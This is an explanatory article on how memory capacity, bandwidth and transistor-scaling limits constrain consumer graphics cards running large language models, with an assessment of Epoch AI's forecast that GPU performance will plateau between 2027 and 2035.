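# The limits of GPU performance gains after the mid-2030s and the future of consumer graphics cards for running large AI models

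## How a language model runs on a graphics card

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a desktop PC and produces the images on its screen. Its main chip, the graphics processing unit or GPU, performs thousands of simple calculations at once. This suits AI models, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Manufacturers now sell some GPUs and other accelerators (chips built for this parallel arithmetic) solely for AI. Most people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, through a hosted service, which runs the model in a datacentre and sends the text back over the internet. Others download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and run it at home on a consumer card, a graphics card sold to the public.

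Two questions about consumer graphics cards in the 2030s are when chips will stop improving at their recent pace and whether a card bought for a home PC will still run useful large models. Forecasts made since 2022 date the slowdown somewhere between 2027 and 2035.

A graphics card's memory size and the rate at which its chip can read that memory largely determine which language models the card can run and how fast. Neither has risen in step with arithmetic speed, according to figures that NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, publishes for its last three top consumer cards. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose by a factor of 2.3, while memory stayed at 24 GB and the reading rate rose by 8%. The RTX 5090 of 2025 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090, at 32 GB, and a 78% higher reading rate. Smaller transistors contributed little to these gains, because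 both cards use the same 4-nanometre class of manufacturing process.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that models small enough for one consumer card match the scores of the most capable models with a lag of roughly 6 to 12 months. While that progress lasts, the same card would run better models each year. Improved cards could still lose their purpose if hosted services became cheap enough or manufacturers gave them too little memory.

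### Speed per chip, per dollar and per watt

Chips can improve in speed per chip, price-performance or energy efficiency. Speed per chip is the number of operations on decimal numbers that a chip completes each second, written as FLOP/s. Price-performance is that speed divided by the chip's price, and energy efficiency is the speed divided by the power the chip draws. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four, and as a rough rule halving the length doubles the speed.

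Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports, mainly from datacentre chips, that speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is 1.3-fold a year. At these rates, speed per chip grows about 110-fold in a decade and computation per dollar grows 16-fold. Rising prices account for the difference. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022.

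Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for how fast energy efficiency improves. One is 40% a year, which would double efficiency in about two years. The other is a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. The slower figure looks more reliable, because Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, which is a doubling every 2.5 years.

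Progress could therefore plateau on one of these measures and continue on another. A manufacturer can raise speed per chip by using more silicon and more electricity, with no gain per dollar or per watt. Some of the recent speed gain in consumer cards came from using more power. The RTX 5090 is 2.9 times as fast as the RTX 3090 in FP32 but only 1.8 times as fast per watt, because the power limit rose from 350 to 575 watts. Speed per dollar can also improve without faster chips if prices fall.

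### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, its parameters, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Software cuts the user's text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The chip turns each token into a row of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by tables of parameters. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

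Reading the prompt and writing the answer load the chip differently. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can process its tokens together, fetching each parameter from memory once and using it many times. The speed of reading is therefore limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. A dense model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 billion operations per token, or about 480 trillion for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 running at its peak dense FP8 rate of 419 trillion operations per second would take a little over one second. The actual time is longer, because real software falls short of the peak and this estimate omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

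The chip must generate the answer one token at a time, however, because each token depends on those before it. It must also fetch the parameters again for each token.

It must also fetch a record of the conversation. In every layer the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing those earlier tokens, the software keeps two rows of numbers for each of them in each layer, known as the key and the value. The size of this cache is:

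*2 × layers × numbers per row × bytes per number × tokens in the conversation*

The last term makes the cache grow in proportion to the length of the text. Epoch AI assumes a cache of 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, each about 7% larger than a gigabyte, GB) for 8,000 tokens, or close to 0.9 megabytes per token. Newer designs often need less because several parts of a layer share the same keys and values.

One of two techniques for reducing the load is quantisation, which stores parameters in fewer bits. Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and home users commonly run them at about four bits. A four-bit number can take only 16 different values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale factor with each block. In NVFP4, a format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell chips, 16 parameters share one eight-bit scale factor, so each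 parameter takes about 4.5 bits in total. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports that NVFP4 often loses less than about 1% in accuracy compared with an eight-bit format, but this figure does not apply to heavier compression.

The other technique is the mixture-of-experts design. The developer divides most of each layer into separate groups of parameters, called experts, and a small routing step selects a few of them for each token. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not the memory needed to hold the model, since the next token may use different experts. Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 31 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

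### The memory budget

A model runs at full speed only if everything it needs fits in the card's own video memory. The requirement has three parts:

**video memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead**

Epoch AI used this formula to find the largest model that one consumer card can hold, with these inputs for an RTX 5090:

- The card's 32 GB equals 29.8 GiB.
- Each parameter takes 0.54 bytes, a typical average for four-bit models once the scale factors are included.
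- The cache takes about 6.6 GiB, for a conversation of 8,000 tokens with eight-bit cache entries.
- The overhead of drivers, working space and fragmented memory takes about 2 GiB.

Cache and overhead leave 21.2 GiB for the model itself. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, that fits about 42 billion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds down to a ceiling of about 40 billion. The same calculation for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, gives about 27 billion. Eight more gigabytes of memory raised the ceiling by nearly half because the cache and overhead stayed the same size.

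The maximum model size falls as the text gets longer. Epoch AI notes that current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output. It estimates that the cache takes up 15 GiB at that length, which leaves room for about 25 billion parameters. A user who needs long documents or long reasoning must therefore choose a smaller model, compress the cache or buy more memory.

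Some users run models that are too large for the card at four bits per parameter, either by compressing the parameters further, which lowers quality, or by leaving part of the model in the PC's main memory, which lowers speed. A dense model of 70 billion parameters occupies 38 GB at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and about 15 GB of it would not fit on an RTX 5090 alongside the cache. The card connects to the rest of the PC through PCI Express Gen 5, which moves about 64 GB per second in each direction, so fetching the missing part would take almost a quarter of a second per token and limit output to about four tokens per second. The PC's processor can do that share of the work instead, but main memory is also far slower than the card's memory.

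### The speed ceiling for one user

The rate at which a chip can read its memory, its memory bandwidth, sets an upper limit on how fast it can write an answer for one person:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, according to NVIDIA. A dense model with 30 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each takes up 16.2 GB, and the card must read all of it for every token. This limits the card to about 110 tokens per second (1,792 ÷ 16.2), or some 80 words, which is far faster than anyone reads. The limit falls as the conversation grows, because the card must also read the cache for each new token. With 8,000 tokens of history, using Epoch AI's figure for cache size, the cache adds 7.1 GB and the limit drops to about 77 tokens per second.

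Almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while the model writes an answer. At 110 tokens per second, a 30-billion-parameter model requires 6.6 trillion operations per second, which is less than 0.5% of the card's peak in FP4 and about 3% of its much lower peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A new card with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth would read prompts faster but write answers at the same speed.

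A mixture-of-experts model can generate tokens much faster than a dense model on the same bandwidth because it reads only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B needs about as much memory as the dense model above but reads only about 1.6 GB of parameters per token, which gives a theoretical ceiling near 1,100 tokens per second. Cache reads and other delays keep real speeds well below that. This design helps when a card has enough memory but too little bandwidth, not when it is short of memory. According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than a dense model the size of its active parameters but worse than a dense model of its full size.

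Batching means serving many requests at once, so that the GPU reads the parameters once to produce a token for each request. According to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, this makes the best use of a GPU, but one person at home rarely has enough requests to combine.

Analysts have begun to measure datacentre hardware in the same terms. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index, published in November 2026, that rates accelerators by memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecast based only on FLOP/s can therefore be far off, and in this case it would have been too low.

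### A consumer card beside a datacentre chip

The largest models are far outside the home budget. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs 540 GB, or 17 RTX 5090 cards for the parameters alone. Setting aside 2 GiB of overhead on each card raises the count to 19, leaving about 27 GB in total for a cache. Seventeen cards would draw up to 9.8 kilowatts. Models of this size are in ordinary commercial use. NVIDIA illustrates the performance of its current datacentre systems with Kimi K2.5, which has one trillion parameters, and a model twice as large.

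Those systems use the Rubin GPU, which is now in full production. The table compares one Rubin GPU with one RTX 5090, using only the manufacturer's figures.

| | RTX 5090 (consumer card) | Rubin GPU (datacentre chip) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM4 | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 11 |
| Peak speed, dense FP4 | 1,676 trillion FLOP/s | 35,000 trillion FLOP/s | 21 |
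| Power | 575 W | 1,800 W (assumed in a June 2026 comparison) | 3 |
| Links to other chips | PCI Express Gen 5 only | NVLink, 3 TB/s, up to 72 chips per rack | |

GDDR7 is the current generation of the memory used on consumer cards. HBM4 is a generation of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips right beside the processor and costs more.

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, exactly double the dense figure in the table. The higher figure applies only to sparse models, in which a fixed pattern of parameters is zero and the chip can skip them. Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 trillion is also for sparse models. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with the other's dense figure would be misleading.

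In June 2026 NVIDIA listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s and its NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. The company has since lowered both, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Many older articles still give the higher numbers.

Rubin's power draw is the least certain entry. The 1,800 watts come from a footnote in the June datasheet, where NVIDIA assumed that value for one Rubin system in a performance comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* put the final rating at 2,300 watts. Either value is compatible with NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, which lists about 24 kilowatts for a complete machine with eight Rubin GPUs, or 3 kilowatts per GPU including processors and networking. At either wattage, Rubin delivers five to seven times the RTX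 5090's dense FP4 arithmetic per watt and about three times its memory bandwidth per watt.

The two products also belong to different generations. NVIDIA (2025) lists 288 GB of memory, up to 8 TB/s of bandwidth and 15,000 trillion FLOP/s in dense FP4 for Blackwell Ultra, the datacentre chip closest in age to the RTX 5090. Blackwell Ultra has nine times the consumer card's memory and arithmetic speed, and about 4.5 times its bandwidth. The datacentre chip one generation later has the same lead over the RTX 5090 in memory, but its lead in bandwidth is more than twice as large.

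For a single user running a model that fits on either chip, memory bandwidth matters most. The 30-billion-parameter model can generate at most about 110 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and about 1,200 on a Rubin GPU. For a model too large for either chip, the speed of the links between chips matters most, because chips that share a model must exchange intermediate results in every layer or pass them from one group of layers to the next. Two Rubin GPUs have enough memory for the trillion-parameter model and a modest cache, and NVLink carries 3 TB per second to and from each of them. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink connector, so the seventeen cards needed to hold the same model and cache would have to exchange data over PCI Express, at less than a twentieth of that rate.

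## Physical limits on chips and the forecast of a plateau by 2035

The RTX 5090 and the Rubin GPU consist of billions of field-effect transistors, microscopic electrical switches in silicon. For decades manufacturers improved chips mainly by making these switches smaller, so that more fitted on a chip and each used less energy. Forecasts of a plateau in the 2030s are based on the expectation that this shrinking will soon end.

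### What stops transistors shrinking

In a field-effect transistor, current flows from a source to a drain through a channel. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel keeps electrons in the source. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and lets the electrons pass. The chip works only if far more current flows when the transistor is on than when it is off.

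Electrons can tunnel through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb over, and this becomes exponentially more likely as the barrier gets thinner. Strikha, Kurchak and Morozovska (2020), in *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel*, estimated how short a silicon channel could be. They took the lowest barrier that can separate a transistor's on and off states at room temperature and calculated that it must be about 1.2 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) wide for an electron to have less than an even chance of tunnelling through. That figure assumes the barrier is equally high along the whole channel. In a working transistor, the drain voltage lowers most of the barrier and leaves electrons a shorter stretch to cross, so the minimum channel length is two to three times greater.

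An even chance of leaking would be useless in a chip with 92 billion transistors, so leakage becomes a problem at longer lengths. In simulations that Strikha and colleagues cite, nearly all of the small off-state current goes over the barrier when the gate is 12 nm long. At 10 nm a few electrons tunnel through it, and at 7 nm a significant share do. At 5 nm so many tunnel that changing the barrier's height no longer controls the current. Channels were already about 10 nm long when they wrote. Straining the silicon makes electrons behave as if they were heavier, which might allow working channels slightly shorter than 5 nm.

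Small transistors also differ more from one another. Manufacturers tune silicon by doping it, or adding a few foreign atoms. At a concentration of 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, a cube of silicon 100 nm across holds about 1,000 of these atoms, give or take 3%. A cube 10 nm across holds one on average, and more than a third of such cubes hold none. This variation would make transistors of the same design switch on at different voltages. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) reports that designers avoided this problem by leaving the channel undoped once gates became shorter than 100 nm.

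Other irregularities remain, such as rough edges and uneven insulators, and their relative effect grows as the parts shrink. The review *Molecular Electronics* lists this sensitivity to small manufacturing errors along with tunnelling and leakage caused by heat. It also suggests that scaling may end at different points for different uses. A desktop card, for example, can tolerate leakage that would drain a phone's battery, because it runs on mains power.

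As a transistor shrinks, the energy needed to switch it approaches the energy of the random motion of molecules due to heat, and a transistor that is too small would turn on and off by chance. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin cites an estimate that this would happen in silicon at a gate length of 4 to 5 nm, and expects the industry to reach that length by 2030. Other semiconductors could allow shorter gates. Constantin also cites Paolo Gargini, who chairs the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the chip industry's joint planning exercise. Gargini predicts that photolithography, which prints circuits with light, will reach its limits around 2029.

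### Why speed per watt stopped improving automatically

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and more efficient. Switching a transistor charges and discharges a tiny capacitor, which takes energy equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, or *CV*². If a manufacturer reduces every dimension and the voltage to 70% of their former values, the capacitance falls to 70%, the square of the voltage to 49% and the switching energy to 34%. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power per unit of area therefore stays the same (2 × 0.34 × 1.4 is close to 1), while a chip of the same size performs almost three times as many operations per second. Engineers call this constant-field scaling, or Dennard scaling.

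The voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor turns off gradually. According to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, each 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage ideally cuts the current tenfold at room temperature. This rate depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor. A manufacturer who lowers the operating voltage must also lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and each 60-millivolt reduction in that switching voltage multiplies the leakage by ten. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. Theorists have derived a minimum of 36 millivolts, but at that level the on and off currents would differ only about fourfold, and Ho and colleagues consider it unrealistic for complex circuits.

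With the voltage fixed, the same shrink to 70% reduces switching energy only to 70%. If manufacturers also made the clock 1.4 times as fast, each square millimetre would produce twice as much heat. They stopped raising clock speeds instead, and Constantin dates the levelling-off to 2004. *An Improved Physics Based Numerical Model of Tunnel FET* (2020) places the break at the 65 nm generation of chip manufacturing and attributes it to the return to constant voltage.

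Efficiency kept improving after that, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite measurements in which operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that smaller transistors still help a little, because capacitance continues to fall with each node even though voltage has almost stopped falling.

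### The Landauer bound and the energy of real chips

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information must leave the system as heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the same bound as 3.48 × 10²⁰ bit operations per joule. The lowest barrier in the tunnelling calculation above is the same energy in different units.

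A switch at the Landauer bound would fail about half the time. *Predictive first-principles simulations* therefore uses a practical floor of about 100 *kT* per switch for logic that must give exact results. Neural networks tolerate some errors and could in principle run below that floor.

Real chips use far more energy than either value. The figures below for gates, wires, FP16 operations and memory come from Ho and colleagues, who warn that these figures vary with the hardware and the task. The FP32 figure comes from *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026). DRAM is the type of memory graphics cards use.

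| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One reliable switch (100 *kT*) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 140 |
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One FP16 operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| One FP32 operation (7 nm process) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 460 million |
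| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

The multiples overstate the room for improvement in arithmetic, because one operation needs many switches. According to *Data Gravity*, the energy needed for an FP32 operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) between the 45 nm and 7 nm processes, while the energy needed to read 64 bits from memory outside the chip stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. That is about 20 picojoules per bit, four times the figure from Ho and colleagues. In both sources, a memory read uses much more energy than a calculation.

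This matters for a home user because generating an answer uses energy mostly to read memory. The 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section performs 60 billion operations per token, which would take about 0.009 joules at the FP16 figure in the table. Fetching its 16.2 GB of parameters takes about 0.65 joules at 5 picojoules per bit. Arithmetic accounts for less than 2% of the total, so even eliminating its energy use would save this user almost nothing. A datacentre gains much more from efficient arithmetic because it batches requests.

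### How much room silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. They considered digital logic in CMOS, the standard silicon technology, and divided the energy of one operation into two parts:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

They left out leakage after calculating that it would be negligible in an optimised chip. They gave each remaining quantity a range:

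- Energy per switch runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound.
- The number of switches for one 4-bit operation runs from 30 to 3,000. The low end assumes a multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch each time. The high end allows for control circuits and other overhead.
- Wire capacitance runs from today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007, down to a tenth of it.
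- Wire length runs from 12.5 to 190 nm per transistor, against roughly 240 nm today. The number of wires matches the number of switches.
- Voltage runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

Ho and colleagues then drew random combinations of values from these ranges. The results centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a leading datacentre chip at the time, performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. They assumed that an operation's energy rises with the square of the number's length in bits, so an FP16 operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, the central estimate is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold, with an even chance that gains stop before about 200-fold.

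The paper's summary table appears to understate the best case for wires by a factor of ten. The inputs for wires give 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The discussion of leakage uses this higher value, and the headline estimate is consistent with it.

At the 40% annual improvement Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the remaining 207-fold gain would take about 16 years. At the slower rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, it would take about 21. Counting from the H100 of 2022, the gains would end around 2038 or 2043. With the wider range of 50- to 1,000-fold, they could end anywhere between 2034 and 2049.

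Later authors have more often reused the estimate than revised it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adopts the 200-fold figure for current technology. It also adds a more distant limit, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips, which assumes that each 8-bit operation erases about ten bits at the Landauer bound. Reliable switches at 100 *kT* would lower that limit by about two orders of magnitude.

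*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues for a much higher floor of about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. But the central estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 3.4 femtojoules for FP16 and 0.2 for four-bit operations. A Rubin GPU running at its peak dense FP4 rate and 1,800 watts already uses only about 50 femtojoules per operation, including the energy used by everything else on the chip. The 100-femtojoule floor therefore cannot apply to short number formats.

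NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion FP16 operations per second for Rubin, or 2.2 × 10¹² per joule at 1,800 watts. That is 1.6 times the H100's efficiency after four years, whereas growth of 40% a year would have given 3.8 times. About 130-fold room for improvement would remain in FP16. In FP4, Rubin is about 240-fold below the central estimate, because real chips gain less from short formats than the square rule implies. The RTX 5090, which has to serve games as well as AI, is about 1,600-fold below it. Consumer cards therefore have more theoretical room to improve than datacentre chips, but manufacturers could achieve much of that improvement only by removing the cards' graphics functions.

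The estimate excludes analogue and optical computing, as well as reversible circuits, which recover most of their energy instead of releasing it as heat. It also excludes most of the energy used to read external memory, because its wire lengths are based on the arithmetic units. For the home user above, this omitted energy is greater than the energy the estimate includes.

### How Epoch AI's plateau model works

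The forecast that GPUs will plateau between 2027 and 2035 comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, while the energy estimate includes no date.

Epoch AI collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It defined performance as peak FP32 speed without tensor cores, the units that modern GPUs use for AI arithmetic. It then looked for features that could cause higher speed and had changed steadily over time. Of 21 candidates six remained, including clock speed, memory size and memory bandwidth. A statistical test that penalises complicated models favoured only two: process size, which is the number in the name of the manufacturing process, and the number of cores, the small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The fitted equation is:

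**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)**

It accounts for 95% of the variation in the data. Doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by 1.9, whereas halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by only about 32%. Shrinking therefore helps mainly by making room for more cores. Across all the cards, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. The year of release predicts process size well but accounts for only 41% of the variation in the number of cores, since manufacturers sell large and small chips at the same time. For the fastest GPUs, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the extremes of the data.

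Speed would grow forever if these trends continued, so Epoch AI imposed two limits. First, process size stops falling at a value drawn at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and about 97% of its weight between 0.7 and 3 nm. The 0.7 nm figure comes from a laboratory transistor whose fin, the upright strip that carries the current, was a single layer of molybdenum disulphide. Once process size stops falling, a manufacturer can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors. Epoch AI assumed a second limit on this reduction, with a median of about 1.35 million transistors per core. The lowest value in its data was 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used for large AI experiments was about 2.5 million.

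Epoch AI ran the projection 1,000 times with different sampled values. In each run, speed follows the historical trend until process size reaches its limit, grows more slowly until the number of transistors per core reaches its limit, and then stops growing. The median dates are 2030 for the limit on process size and 2033 for the limit on transistors per core. The projected plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second) in FP32.

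The dates depend on which cards the trend follows. If it follows the median GPU instead of the fastest, the limits arrive in 2034 and 2039, and the final speed is higher, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An average card should not end up faster than the best one, and Epoch AI regards this projection as an overestimate. Epoch AI also made a projection using only FinFETs, transistors with upright fins, which shrank faster. This put the limits earlier but relied on few data points.

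Epoch AI also converted the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years, which looks like a mistake. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second completes about 10²² in three years, so the figure would be right only if the card cost one dollar. At $2,000 per card, the range becomes roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

### How the forecast compares with cards sold since

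Chips on sale today are already in the predicted range. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 at 104.8 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, just above the lower edge of 10¹⁴, and the Rubin GPU at 130 trillion. The transistor counts in the table come from NVIDIA for the consumer cards and from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* for Rubin. The last two rows are calculated from the others and from NVIDIA's core counts and chip areas.

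| | RTX 3090 (2020) | RTX 4090 (2022) | RTX 5090 (2025) | Rubin GPU (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed, trillion FLOP/s | 35.6 | 82.6 | 104.8 | 130 |
| Process name | 8 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| Transistors, billions | 28.3 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 336 |
| Transistors per core, millions | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 | |
| Transistors per mm², millions | 45 | 125 | 123 | |

The overall trend has held up well. Epoch AI found that the speed of top GPUs doubled every 2.69 years. Starting from the RTX 3090, that rate gives about 108 trillion FLOP/s for early 2025, within 4% of the RTX 5090's speed. If the trend continued from there, it would reach the upper end of the forecast plateau range, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in late 2033.

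The growth was uneven, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts the latest gain, from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, at 27%, compared with about 80% if the trend had held. The two cards share a manufacturing process, so the shortfall does not show that physical limits slowed the growth.

Given the RTX 5090's core count and process name, however, the model's fitted equation gives about 65 trillion FLOP/s, well below the listed figure. One reason is that Epoch AI left out clock speed because it had barely grown. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, though, the boost clock rose from 1.7 to 2.4 gigahertz, which accounts for about a third of the FP32 gain on a logarithmic scale. The model came close on speed partly because gains it left out, such as this one, made up the difference.

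The number of transistors per core has risen further above the assumed floor. Epoch AI expected designers to fit more cores by making each one simpler. NVIDIA has instead used many of its extra transistors for other things, such as a second-level cache 16 times as large as the RTX 3090's. Rubin shows the same choice more clearly, with 3.6 times as many transistors as the RTX 5090, on two pieces of silicon, but only 24% more FP32 speed. FP32 speed could level off because manufacturers no longer try to raise it, long before transistors reach any limit.

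Speed has grown much faster in the low-precision formats that AI models use. Tensor cores give the RTX 5090 a dense FP4 rate 16 times its FP32 rate, and in Rubin the ratio is about 270. Both chips therefore exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP4. Epoch AI's forecast covers FP32 without tensor cores, so these rates do not contradict it, but its range of dates matters little to someone running a language model. The forecast also omits memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a model answers. Epoch AI notes that it also leaves out the possible benefits of stacking transistors in three dimensions.

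The greatest weakness is the use of process names. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size "seems to be a made-up term" but found that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of the transistor. The names are now a poor guide to the size of any particular part. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*, the process NVIDIA calls 4 nm is a variant of the manufacturer TSMC's 5 nm process. On average, each transistor on the RTX 5090's chip takes up an area equal to a square about 90 nm on a side. Ho and colleagues report that neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart on a "3 nm" process, and that the 2022 IRDS roadmap projected this distance would fall only to 38 nm by 2037.

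Epoch AI's size limit mixes dimensions in a similar way. The studies behind it refer to the length of a gate, the thickness of an insulator and the width of a fin. A manufacturer could sell a "1 nm" process without any of these parts measuring 1 nm, so the date when the name reaches the limit has no fixed physical meaning. The error could go either way, since gate spacing may stop shrinking before 2030, while the number of transistors on a chip may keep rising well after that year. Transistors per square millimetre would have been a better variable because it measures the density that shrinking is supposed to increase.

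### The case that density can still rise 20- to 100-fold

Epoch AI itself cites an opposing argument from 2021 by Veedrac, a pseudonymous technology writer, that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well manufacturers can build in three dimensions.

GPUs at the time had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and the industry's IRDS roadmap implied around 1 billion by 2028 without any stacking, a 20-fold increase. The RTX 5090, released since then, is only about 2.5 times as dense as those earlier GPUs. Even at 1 billion per square millimetre, each transistor would occupy a square 32 nm across, which is many times the distance over which electrons tunnel.

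Stacking transistors in layers would add many more. A block of silicon 30 mm square and 4 mm high, with 100 layers at that density, would hold about 90 trillion transistors, nearly a thousand times as many as the RTX 5090. It would still use around 2 billion atoms per transistor. Memory makers sold flash chips with 144 layers in 2021, so tall structures are possible in principle. On this view, the limits in the literature apply to one way of arranging transistors on a flat surface, and engineers have strong reasons to find other arrangements once that one stops yielding gains.

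Engineers have overcome some predicted limits before. In the early 2000s, industry roadmaps predicted that leakage would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that put leakage's share below 2%. FinFETs, whose gates wrap around the channel, had cut leakage by orders of magnitude. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews other limits that engineers circumvented and distinguishes loose limits, which are far from current practice, from tight ones. The Landauer bound is a loose limit, and the voltage needed to turn a transistor off is a tight one.

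Heat is the main objection. Shrinking transistors without cutting the energy each one uses produces more heat per square millimetre, and stacking makes this worse because the inner layers have no exposed surface to cool. A hundred layers, each drawing as much as an RTX 5090, would need 57.5 kilowatts. Flash memory avoids the problem because most of it is idle at any moment.

Defenders of the argument reply that manufacturers run GPUs at inefficiently high clock speeds. With more transistors, they could run each one more slowly and at a lower voltage. Reducing the voltage by a fifth cuts switching energy by 36%. Designers can also build cooling channels into the stack. Lowering the voltage does help, but leakage prevents it from falling much further. The disagreement is therefore about whether density or power limits chips, and power seems to be the tighter constraint for a card in a home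 PC.

Four years later the evidence was mixed. The IRDS had moved its target of an 8 nm half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring parallel wires, from 2028 to 2033. The densest chips on sale in late 2025 had only about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than those of 2020, whereas the earlier trend of a doubling every 2.5 years would have given a fourfold increase. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown, because the 2020 chips were ahead of the trend and the next process had not yet appeared in products. On-chip memory improved even less, with the newest processes expected to increase its density by less than 20% after a long gap. There was little news of most of the new memory technologies that had looked promising in 2021.

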